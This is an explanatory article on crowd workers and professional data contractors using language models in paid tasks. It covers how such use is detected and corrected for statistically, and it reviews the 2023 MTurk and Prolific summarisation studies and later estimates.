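# Language model use by crowd workers and professional data contractors

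## Who does this work, and what counts as using a language model for it?

Companies and researchers pay people to do small tasks online, such as answering a questionnaire, summarising an article, labelling a photograph, or deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. Much of this work exists because the client wants human judgement, either to study it or to use it as a standard for training and testing a program. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, these workers have had easy access to large language models, programs that produce fluent text in reply to a written request. Some let a model do part or all of the job, often against the client's rules.

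The workforce has two overlapping parts. Crowd workers do short paid tasks for many clients through an open online platform. Data contractors write, rate or check material for training or testing AI models, usually through a data vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their work to AI developers. Any researcher with a budget can run a study on a crowd platform, and several have measured language model use there. But vendors work under confidentiality agreements, so what we know about their contractors comes from leaked documents, workers' testimony and company statements.

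### Crowd workers

The oldest large platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which Amazon launched in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up. She lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among the tasks. Amazon advertised a similar range of tasks to clients, from drawing boxes around objects in pictures (for computer vision systems) to collecting information from restaurant menus.

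MTurk clients, whom Amazon called requesters, paid by the task. Under the rules in Amazon's *FAQs*, a requester had 30 days to approve or reject a piece of work, and the worker's earnings appeared only on approval. Amazon took no part in that decision. Each task had a time limit, after which it went back to the pool for someone else. Nobody watched workers while they worked. The checks on them were the requester's decision, their reputation and a daily cap on tasks, which Amazon justified partly as a way of ensuring "independent, human judgement".

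Prolific, a platform with many academic clients, pays participants a fixed sum per study but enforces a minimum hourly rate. In its own example, £3 for a 20-minute study works out to £9 an hour. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the minimum is £6 or $8 an hour and the recommended rate is £9 or $12, and the company calculates the actual rate from participants' median completion time. Prolific also verifies identities and runs more than 110 quality checks, some of them aimed at language model misuse, according to its *Participant vetting and identifiers*. Clients can add a check on how participants behave while answering. Prolific tells participants in *What are authenticity checks?* that a flag brings a warning and repeated flags bring a temporary restriction, but that the researcher decides whether to reject the work. CloudResearch runs another platform for the same research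 market.

Clients collect more than survey answers from crowd workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) questioned 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, most of them in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A hundred had gathered free-text answers from crowd workers, 53 of them on Prolific and 47 on MTurk. Their most common purpose was to have people evaluate model output (58%), followed by annotation for qualitative analysis (45%), training data for machine learning (38%), behavioural or cognitive studies (35%) and opinion surveys (33%). Behavioural studies would presumably rank higher in a sample of psychologists.

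### Data contractors

Vendors recruit specialists as well as large numbers of workers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that around 30,000 people work by the hour for Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, including lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths. Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI sell similar services. Scale AI recruits through a subsidiary, Outlier, and its customers in March 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Contractors often do not know which customer they are working for. Outlier gives its clients and projects code names, has contractors sign non-disclosure agreements and forbids them to discuss their guesses about who the client is.

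AlgorithmWatch's reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all worked on language models, writing prompts, judging the answers for correctness and concision, or comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate the replies and criticise them for faults such as flattery or making the chatbot sound like a person. Contractors also write scoring rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer.

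Data contractors are paid by the hour, but not always at the full rate. A British contractor for Outlier started at $15 an hour and spent about 12 unpaid hours in training alongside 36 paid hours. Outlier also sets a time limit for each task. The rate drops after that limit, and on some projects a contractor who still has not finished gets nothing. Hourly contractors on those projects face much the same time pressure as MTurk workers, although more money is at stake.

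Professional data contractors work under closer supervision than workers on the crowd platforms. An on-screen timer records Outlier contractors' hours. The OpenAI work that Cox investigated can involve more than ten thousand contractors across projects, and a second tier of contractors reviews what the others submit. These reviewers' duties include spotting AI use, and vendors have dismissed people for using AI.

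Some people belong to both workforces. Prolific's sales page *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI* offers AI laboratories preference data, human evaluations and rubric design. The company staffs part of this work with "AI Taskers", whom it picks from its best-performing ordinary participants. According to Prolific's *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand*, the Taskers' final assessment consists of ranking model outputs, finding factual errors and writing structured responses. The same person could fill in a psychology questionnaire and help to train a chatbot on one account.

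### Why the client wants a person

Human feedback means the ratings, comparisons, corrections and written examples that people supply for training or evaluating a model. Developers train a model to imitate the written examples directly. For comparisons, a contractor picks the better of two answers, and the developer uses many such choices to build a second program, a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model towards answers with high predicted scores. Developers also use human grades and reference answers to measure how well the finished model performs. Human feedback is worth paying for only if the person adds something that the models do not already contain. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and passes on the reply, the reward model is trained on the chatbot's preferences labelled as human, and any mistake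 that the chatbot and the new model share goes uncorrected. Developers sometimes train on model-written ratings deliberately, but then they know where the ratings came from and pay far less for them.

Workers also need to be independent of one another. Velutharambath and colleagues describe diverse, independent human input as the basic assumption of crowdsourcing. Without independence, a majority vote can be no more accurate than a single label. If five people label an item, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead paste the item into one chatbot that is also right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the client has paid for four labels that add no accuracy.

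### Ways of using a model

A typical contractor's task is to read two answers to a medical question, choose the better one and justify the choice in three sentences. A worker who pastes everything into a chatbot and submits its verdict and reasons is delegating, which means letting the model produce the answer. She might instead use the model for polishing, where she chooses for herself, drafts her reasons and has the model tidy the grammar. She might also write her reasons in her own language and have the model translate them. Finally, she can use the model as a check by asking, after she has chosen, whether she overlooked a factual error.

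Automated agents can complete a whole study while the worker does something else. An agent joins a language model to software that controls a web browser, so it can read the page, click through the consent form, type the answers and submit them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the open-source Browser Use as examples. Such tools can hand control back to a person when a CAPTCHA appears, and one person can run them on several studies at once. Prolific has separate checks for agents and for human participants who consult a chatbot.

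Rilla and colleagues divide these uses differently. They reserve "full delegation" for agents that complete whole studies. Their "partial mediation" covers translation and help with wording, but also pasting a study's instructions into ChatGPT for guidance. They add that the two lie on a continuum with no clear cutoffs. The medical task supports this, since a check that makes the worker reverse her verdict is close to delegation, as is "polishing" that turns four typed words into a paragraph.

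The harm from using a language model depends on what the client is collecting. Correcting grammar doesn't change which of two answers a worker chooses, but it spoils a study of how people write. It may also distort the opinions people express. Velutharambath and colleagues cite work which found that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned use

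Language model use is unsanctioned if the client has forbidden it, or if the client expected human work and was not told. Clients and platforms have different rules. Prolific's *Submission Guidelines* prohibit AI assistance unless the researcher specifically requests it, as some do, for instance, when studying how people work with chatbots. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises clients to leave the company's chatbot checks off for tasks that require outside sources, such as summarising a Wikipedia article. Amazon's FAQs for MTurk prohibited robots, scripts and "other automated methods". That phrase plainly covers an agent, but it is unclear whether it covers using a language model to correct a paragraph's grammar. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

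Researchers disagree about when crowd workers should be allowed to use language models. Of the 120 who answered this question in a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 said that model use in crowdsourcing is never acceptable. Sixty-one described situations where some assistance would be acceptable, most often editing or grammar (22 people). Forty mentioned studies where model use is itself the subject. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents reported using generative AI to fill in parts of it, a borderline case because nobody had asked them not to.

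The rules fit translation worst. A Brazilian nurse who takes on the medical task above might read English well but write it slowly. She compares the two answers, sees that one gives a dangerous dose, writes her reasons in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate them into English. The judgement is entirely hers, and it is what the vendor hired her for. Six of the 120 researchers said unprompted that supporting non-native speakers was an acceptable use. Yet on Prolific she would break the default rule. As a reviewer on the OpenAI work that Cox describes, she would break an explicit one, since the instructions he obtained bar reviewers from using AI, "including Grammarly and AI translation".

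There is a case for the strict rule, because a reviewer cannot easily tell a translated judgement from a delegated one, and if the developer trains on the written critique as well as on the choice, the model learns from a chatbot's phrasing. But her use is unsanctioned without being delegation, so whether a worker broke the rule and whether she delegated the judgement are separate questions. A questionnaire that asks workers whether they used an AI tool will count her, but a client who wants to know how many of its judgements came from a machine should not.

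### Share of workers and share of submissions

Sources report language model use as two different percentages. The worker-level rate is the share of workers who used a language model at least once in the period or study. The submission-level rate is the share of submitted items that were made with one. Suppose 100 workers do 20 tasks each, and 40 of them use a model on a quarter of their tasks. The worker-level rate is 40%. Those 40 workers each made 5 items with a model, or 200 of the 2,000 items submitted, so the submission-level rate is 10%.

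That calculation assumes equal workloads, but people who use a model may well take on more tasks because it saves them time. If the 40 users do 40 tasks each and the other 60 workers do 10 each, there are 2,200 submissions in total. The users still use a model for a quarter of their tasks, or 400 submissions, so the submission-level rate rises to 18%.

The worker-level rate also grows with the length of the period, because one use is enough to count. If every worker uses a model on a random 5% of tasks, about 64% of them will have used one at least once after 20 tasks, while the submission-level rate is still 5%. When each person in a study submits a single answer, the two rates are equal, and the result can't be used to estimate how often those people use a model over a week of work. The best-known estimate, made on MTurk in 2023, comes from one short summarising task.

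Published figures do not always follow either definition. The 44% reported by Velutharambath and colleagues is the share of researchers who noticed model use at least once in their data, which does not establish either rate. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a 2026 article, reported in its main text evidently model-mediated responses in "up to 45% of submissions". The published version gives 45% as the share of participants in a pilot study who copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question, and calls this a sign of potential model use. Participants may copy a question to put it into a chatbot, but they may also do so to use a dictionary.

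## How can anyone tell that a worker used a language model?

A client rarely sees a worker consult a chatbot, so it has to infer this from the submitted answer and sometimes a log of activity in the browser window. Two rates describe how well a detection method works. Sensitivity is the share of model-written items that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written items that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a method that flags every item has perfect sensitivity.

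### General-purpose detectors

A detector is a program that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. It computes a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors base the score on how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to pick more predictable words than people do. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

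Detection programs were little help with questionnaires in 2023, when Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues called them "completely unusable" in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*. Commercial detectors are now much better, at least on long texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. Each detector missed at most 2 of the 297 passages that three recent models wrote from a short, plain prompt. Of 495 human passages from before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and at least 24% of the scientific ones.

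But few crowd workers write 500 words. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 of them about drones and privacy. On one typical open question, the median answer from participants they did not suspect of using a model was 12 words. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, included passages of under 50 words in their tests of detectors. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human-written passages in any genre and missed few of the machine-written ones. GPTZero had a similar false positive rate but missed 12% to 20% of the short reviews written by two of the four models. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. Pangram's results are encouraging, but the test had only about 160 human-written passages, all from reviews, blogs and news.

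Janga and Zhan (2026) explain in *How Short Is Too Short?* that many detectors average a score over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, so the result varies more by chance when the text is short. For Binoculars, a freely available detector, they set a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens. The same threshold flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens (seven or eight words). A separate threshold for each length brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of the machine passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports a similar decline in every detector tested when student essays shrink from about 300 words to 50.

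The test closest to crowd work is *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026), which used real answers from three surveys from before 2020, so people had certainly written them. It compared these with three kinds of machine version: answers a model wrote from the question alone, real answers a model had polished, and whole surveys filled in by an agent imitating a particular respondent. It measured how likely a detector was to score a random machine response higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. Depending on the survey, the best result from six detectors was 0.81 to 0.93 for answers written from the question alone, 0.64 to 0.74 for polished answers, and 0.55 to 0.68 for agents' answers.

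The agent test was hard for detectors because each agent worked from a description of a real respondent's style and habits, and a final pass removed signs of machine writing. A worker who just tells an agent to fill in the form is probably easier to catch. The six detectors also did not include Pangram or GPTZero. The weak result on polished text is harder to discount, because polishing keeps the respondent's own content and length.

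GPTZero and Pangram label text "mixed" when it is part human and part machine. Counting that label as model use should catch more workers who polish their writing with a model, but it also produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests both products on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Their "AI" labels produced very few false positives. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

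### Detectors trained for one task

A client that has old human answers to the same task can train its own detector. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) did this for summaries of medical abstracts on Prolific, following an earlier MTurk study that used a similar classifier. The researchers took 724 summaries that crowd workers wrote for a 2019 study, had two OpenAI models write 1,440 summaries of the same abstracts, and trained a small language model to tell the two sets apart. On examples held back from training, the detector found more than 96.5% of the machine-written summaries, and over 99% of the summaries it flagged were machine-written.

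Training a classifier on answers to the task itself removes many irrelevant differences in topic, format and length. But the classifier's high scores come from tests on machine summaries written with the same two prompts and the same models as the training examples. A worker may use a different model, a different prompt or only a few of the model's sentences, and how often the classifier would catch such text is unknown. The method also needs human answers from before late 2022. A new task has none, and a client that collects new answers from crowd workers cannot be sure that people wrote them.

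### Behavioural traces

A survey page can record what a worker does while answering, such as typing, copying, pasting and switching browser tabs. These records are called behavioural traces. Rilla and colleagues suggest also logging how long the worker holds down each key, how often she presses backspace and where the cursor rests. They warn that recording which other pages a participant visits may break legal or institutional rules, so a client can usually learn that a worker left the page, but not where she went.

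Xu and Malkin logged copying and pasting by survey participants on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. A single copy or paste was weak evidence of model use, since 31% of participants did one or the other, so they used two narrower rules. One flagged participants who copied survey text and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. The other flagged participants who pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in the chatbot's window, which the participant deleted before submitting. The rules miss anyone who enters a model's words without pasting, and they can wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor.

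Tab switching was much less informative. A rule that flagged everyone who switched tabs at least once per open question agreed with the main classification (pasting or self-report) for 79.9% of participants. A rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because the main classification flagged only 46 of the 199 participants.

Many researchers also look for unusually fast work. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed model use, 28 relied on this sign. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected were, if anything, slower than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although the difference was not statistically significant. Speed is better evidence on a long task. Veselovsky and colleagues treated a summary as suspect if the worker would have had to read faster than 400 words a minute and type faster than 80. For a 400-word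 abstract and a 100-word summary, the cutoff would be two and a quarter minutes.

Agents leave different traces. *FP-Agent* (2026) records some that paste whole answers, some that fill a text field without keystrokes, and some that type with only a few milliseconds between keys. An answer that appears without typing or pasting is suspicious in itself, but agents differ so much that a rule written to detect one will miss another.

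For rating work, activity logs may be the only evidence. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks the one it recommends, submits no text for a detector to examine. The log might show that she copied both answers and left the page for a minute, but not whether she had made up her mind before asking the chatbot.

### Asking the worker

Asking workers at the end of the task costs almost nothing, and it is the only method here that lets researchers ask directly whether a worker delegated the task or only fixed grammar. But workers have a reason to deny using a model, since they could lose money or their account. Veselovsky and colleagues promised that an admission would affect neither. They compared the replies with two strong signs of model use, impossible speed and the stray line breaks sometimes found in text copied from ChatGPT's web page. Of the 31 workers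 caught by these signs, only 11 admitted using a model. Another 31 workers, whom the other methods had missed, also admitted it.

All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including the five whom the pasting rules had flagged. On MTurk, 19 of 49 participants admitted using it, and the rules had already flagged 17 of those 19. Some of these admissions may be meaningless, because people who click at random will sometimes click "yes". In a separate test, the two commercial agents that completed the survey reported AI use in 61 of 63 runs. Their instructions did not tell them to lie about it, but a dishonest worker could add that instruction.

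### Patterns across answers

When several workers use the same few chatbots, they give similar answers. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 participants suspected of using a chatbot named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. On a longer question, the suspected users' answers were also closer in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.35 among the rest.

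Such a pattern can show that something is wrong with a dataset without identifying who caused it. Thirty of the suspects did not name a scientist, and the one unsuspected participant who did may simply admire scientists. The method also works only for questions that people would naturally answer differently. If one of two chatbot answers contains an obvious error, honest contractors will all choose the other, so their agreement doesn't show whether they used a language model.

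Patterns across one respondent's answers can also help. In one of Wang and colleagues' surveys, agents typically filled in ten open fields, while people filled in two. In another, the shortest answer was typically six words long for an agent and two for a person. The researchers combined four measures of this kind and compared each respondent with only five people known to be human. At a false positive rate of 5%, the combination caught 28% of the agents, while the best existing detector caught 12%.

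### Human judges

Many clients check by reading the answers. In 2023 Lebrun and colleagues found that people could tell whether a person or a model had written a questionnaire answer 76% of the time. Experience with language models seems to matter a great deal. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine people to sort articles into human and machine writing. The four who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they were confident in their verdicts. The five who often wrote with such models caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3% to 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

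The five experts judged articles of up to 1,000 words, which provide far more evidence than a survey answer. Even so, one expert caught none of the machine-written articles in the hardest test, where those articles were designed to seem human. A vendor that gives each submission to one reviewer has no majority vote to correct that reviewer's mistakes.

Xu and Malkin tested human judgement on short answers from real crowd workers. Two raters independently scored each response from 1 to 5 for how likely a language model was to have written it, and a response was suspected if its average score was above 3. The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was .718, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They suspected 17.9% of responses. Of the suspected participants, 80% had also been flagged by the pasting rules or had reported using AI. The raters did not suspect eleven participants whom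 those methods had flagged, and they suspected six whom no other method had flagged.

The published counts are not quite consistent. If six people are 20% of the suspects, there were 30 suspects, but 17.9% of the 199 participants is about 36. Depending on which total is used, the raters did not flag between a quarter and a third of the participants whom the other methods had flagged. The 80% overlap doesn't measure the raters' accuracy, because nobody knows who used a model. Xu and Malkin also devised their pasting rules after reading all the responses, so the two methods are not fully independent. The overlap does suggest that in 2025 most suspected users made little effort to hide their use of a model.

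### Correcting for a detector's errors

A flagged share is not yet an estimate of model use, because it leaves out the items the detector missed and includes the ones it flagged wrongly. If both error rates are known, simple algebra removes them. Let *p* be the true share of model-written answers, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The detector flags a fraction *s* of the model-written answers and a fraction *f* of the human ones, so the flagged share *q* is

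*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *q* − *f* = (*s* − *f*) × *p*, and therefore

**true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

Veselovsky and colleagues applied an equivalent correction to their Prolific summaries. Their classifier had flagged 33.3%, and the corrected estimate was 35.4%. The change was small because the classifier made few errors on the examples used to check it.

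A hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If it flags 20% of answers, the true rate of language model use is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 20%, because the missed items and false alarms happen to be equal in number. If it flags 8%, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.75, or only 4%.

Low rates are the hardest to measure because false alarms then make up so much of the flagged share. Suppose the false positive rate in this example is really 2% or 8% instead of 5%, while the sensitivity stays at 0.80:

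| Flagged share | True rate if 2% are false positives | True rate if 5% are | True rate if 8% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 8% | 8% | 4% | 0% |

At the higher flagged share, a three-point error in the false positive rate doesn't change the conclusion that about a fifth of answers came from a model, but at the lower share it determines whether the estimate shows any model use at all. Chance adds more uncertainty. With 200 answers and 8% flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the share written by a model runs from zero to about 9%, even if both error rates are exactly right. A larger sample narrows that interval but doesn't correct a wrong false positive rate.

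A detector's false positive rate depends on the kind of text, so a rate measured on one kind can easily be wrong for another. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for 50-token passages from three sources combined, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. The safest way to measure the rate is to run the detector on answers to the same question written before ChatGPT, as the admissions study did with essays.

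Sensitivity is harder to measure, since it requires answers that real workers are known to have written with a model. Xu and Malkin tried to collect such answers by assigning 88 student volunteers to use a model or not, but the students behaved unlike online workers. Some left long chatbot answers uncut, which made them easy to spot. Researchers usually use text they generate themselves instead, nearly always full answers. If many workers only use a model to polish their own writing, the detector's sensitivity is lower than assumed, and the corrected figure understates how many used a model at all. It may still be a fair estimate of how many had a model write the answer for them.

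### Estimates for a group and accusations against a person

The correction can give a sound estimate of how many workers used a model, but it does not identify who was wrongly flagged, so an accusation against any one worker can still be unsound. Suppose the invented detector examines one answer from each of 1,000 workers, 40 of whom used a model. It flags 32 of those 40, along with 5% of the other 960, which is 48 people. The formula recovers the correct rate of 4% from these 80 flags, but 60% of the flagged workers did not use a model. If 200 of the 1,000 had used one, the detector would flag 160 of them and 40 of the others, so one accusation in five would still be false.

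Two detectors can also flag similar shares of texts but differ on which texts they flag. On the first set of Prolific summaries from Veselovsky and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 28.5% and their own classifier flagged 33.3%. In their second, larger study, the two detectors classified about one summary in seven differently.

Clients act on individual suspicions. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' study who had noticed model use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Only five had used an automated detector. Most relied on writing style or speed, and they are unlikely to have known the false positive rate for either. Vendors that dismiss contractors on a reviewer's judgement have the same problem, and a false positive can deprive a contractor of income.

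Checking more of the same person's work with the same detector is a weak safeguard, because its errors tend to repeat. Janga and Zhan cite earlier findings that detectors flag the writing of non-native speakers as machine-written, and someone whose ordinary English sets off a detector once will probably set it off again. They advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Other kinds of evidence are stronger, such as an admission or a chatbot's button label in the pasted text.

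## What did the first studies find in 2023?

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, three researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, paid MTurk workers to summarise medical texts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). This became the best-known estimate on the subject. A month later, a larger team gave the same task to workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used one.

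### The MTurk study

The task came from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people pass it on, as in the game of telephone. Workers condensed abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, other workers condensed those summaries, and so on for several rounds. The experiment needed human writing because its purpose was to learn what people leave out or distort.

In 2023 the researchers kept only the first step. Each worker received an abstract of about 400 words on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease or nutrition, and had to convey its most important information in about 100 words. Workers earned $1 per summary, or $15 an hour based on the researchers' estimate of about four minutes per summary. Around 1 June, the researchers collected 48 summaries from 44 workers, and 46 remained after they removed duplicates. The task page also logged keystrokes, copying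 and pasting.

The researchers tested GPTZero on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it detected only six, so they trained their own classifier. They used the 16 original abstracts and 128 good summaries from the 2019 experiment as human-written examples, and 320 ChatGPT summaries, 20 for each abstract, as machine-written examples. They generated the ChatGPT summaries with the same instructions that the workers saw. They suspected that many workers had done the same, since the log showed workers copying the instructions.

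The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training. In a harder test, on abstracts that were not in its training data, it got 97% right. These are good scores, but the first test set contained only about 70 texts, so one mistake would lower that score by more than a percentage point.

The number of summaries counted as machine-written depended on the classifier's confidence threshold. The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at a threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. These two counts give the range in the headline, and they differ by the six summaries that scored between 50% and 98%.

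The 33–46% range shows the estimates at the strict and loose thresholds, not a margin of error. Because the study had only 46 summaries, recruiting different workers could have produced a very different result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 45% at the strict threshold and from 31% to 61% at the loose one. These intervals don't account for mistakes by the classifier.

Almost every worker wrote a single summary, so the estimate serves as both a worker-level and a submission-level rate.

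### Checks against the paste log

The classifier used only the finished text, so the researchers could use the log of pasting as a separate check. In 41 of the 46 cases, the worker had pasted something. The other five workers typed the whole summary into the box, and the classifier labelled all five summaries human at the strict threshold.

That is the right result, but five summaries is a very small sample. Even if the classifier's labels were unrelated to pasting, all five would have been labeled human about one time in eight.

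Pasting alone is also weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted difficult phrases or the entire abstract and then rearranged them. To distinguish these workers from those who pasted from a chatbot, the researchers measured the longest unbroken run of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, that run was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the pasted text probably came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of these 13 as machine-written. The other three may be ChatGPT summaries that it missed, or summaries that people drafted in a word processor.

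The other five flagged summaries are harder to interpret. Each shared a continuous passage with the abstract that was at least a tenth of the abstract's length, or roughly 200 characters. These summaries may mix copied and generated text or be false alarms. If all five were false alarms, the strict count would fall from 15 to 10, or 22%. Overall, the log supports the claim that a substantial minority of these workers pasted in a model's text, but it doesn't establish whether the share was closer to a fifth or a half.

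### The Prolific study

The original three researchers then repeated the task on a larger scale with colleagues at Prolific and Microsoft Research. On 3 July 2023, 168 Prolific workers each summarised one of the 16 abstracts for £9 an hour. The team trained a new classifier on more examples than before.

Veselovsky and colleagues turned the classifier's probabilities into a rate in three ways. The simplest was to count every summary with a probability above 50%. They also adjusted the probabilities to match the classifier's actual accuracy more closely, then averaged them. If three summaries have probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, counting gives two out of three, or 67%, while averaging gives 53%. Finally, they corrected the simple count for the classifier's known error rates, as the previous section described.

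| Platform and sample | How the researchers counted | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 46 summaries | Probability above 98% | 33% | 20% to 45% |
| MTurk, 46 summaries | Probability above 50% | 46% | 31% to 61% |
| Prolific, 168 summaries | Probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9% to 40.1% |
| Prolific, 168 summaries | Average of adjusted probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8% to 40.6% |
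| Prolific, 168 summaries | Count corrected for errors | 35.4% | 27.8% to 43.0% |

The three Prolific estimates are similar, but all depend on the same classifier, so a systematic error in how it classified these workers' writing would make all three wrong.

The paste log is better evidence of model use. It shows that 53% of the Prolific workers copied and pasted text, compared with 89% on MTurk. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of those by workers who had not. The classifier's input did not include copying data, so a gap this large is hard to explain unless it was detecting real model use.

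The 9% could be workers who retyped a chatbot's answer, or people whom the classifier wrongly flagged. In the worst case, if all of them were false positives and the classifier wrongly flags 9% of everything people write, the correction formula gives a true rate of about 28%. Combining the classifier with GPTZero gave 28.4%. The researchers repeated the task on 23 July, mainly to test ways of preventing model use, and estimated a rate of 27.6% in the group that worked without restrictions. The plausible estimates for this task on Prolific in July 2023 therefore range from 28% to 35%, with several percentage points of sampling error on either side.

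The version that Veselovsky and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 gives the number of workers as 161 instead of the original 168, but leaves every percentage unchanged. The percentages evidently come from the original count, since 56 out of 168 is 33.3% and no whole number out of 161 rounds to that figure. A difference of seven workers could not have changed the result much.

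### CloudResearch's reply

CloudResearch disputed that the problem was so large. Its *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* describes how the company gave the same open-ended survey questions to three groups of participants on its platform, Connect. One group received no instructions about AI, one was asked not to use it, and one was warned not to. The company reports detecting "considerably less" ChatGPT use than other studies had.

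CloudResearch does not say how much less, and its post gives no figure for the group without instructions, the only group comparable with the workers in the EPFL team's first two studies. To detect model use, the company combined ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, with Sentry, its own screening product, and it concedes that neither is foolproof. A detector that misses many short answers would produce a low count even if many workers used a model. CloudResearch also has a financial interest in a low count, because it earns its money from researchers who trust its participants.

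Prolific had the same commercial interest, yet two of its employees co-authored an estimate of about a third on its platform, which makes that figure somewhat more credible.

Still, CloudResearch may well be right about its own survey. Its participants answered questions, while the EPFL team's workers had to summarise a clinical trial, and the summarising studies don't imply that people would use a chatbot equally often for both tasks. The two sides could both be right, in which case they would disagree only about which task represents online research.

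### How far the results carry

The first study's small sample is its most obvious weakness, but now its least important one. The Prolific study had 168 workers and a much narrower interval, and the lower end is still about a quarter. However, the two studies share a method, a task and three researchers, so the second is a replication by the same group rather than an independent confirmation.

The choice of task matters far more. The EPFL researchers picked summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. A worker who reads 250 words a minute would need more than a minute and a half to read the abstract, leaving less than two and a half of the estimated four minutes to write 100 words about a medical study. A chatbot can write the summary in seconds from the unedited instructions. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether the result would hold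 for other tasks, especially ones that are hard for models. They speculated that it might extend to any writing task whose instructions a worker could paste into a chatbot.

Later evidence suggests that the EPFL findings do not extend to most crowd work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the Prolific records of 408 regular ChatGPT users with their chat histories and found that they had used ChatGPT for only 1% of submissions (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). The records start in December 2022, so they cover the summer of the two EPFL studies, and the rate did not rise detectably over the next two and a half years.

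Sehgal and colleagues consider the two results compatible, since use can be common on particular tasks and rare overall. If a third of submissions on tasks like the summaries involve ChatGPT, such tasks can make up at most about 3% of these workers' submissions, because otherwise they alone would push the overall rate above 1%. That seems plausible for a platform where many studies are questionnaires. The chat histories leave out Gemini, Claude and other chatbots, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher, but workers would have to use those chatbots a great deal to bring it near a third.

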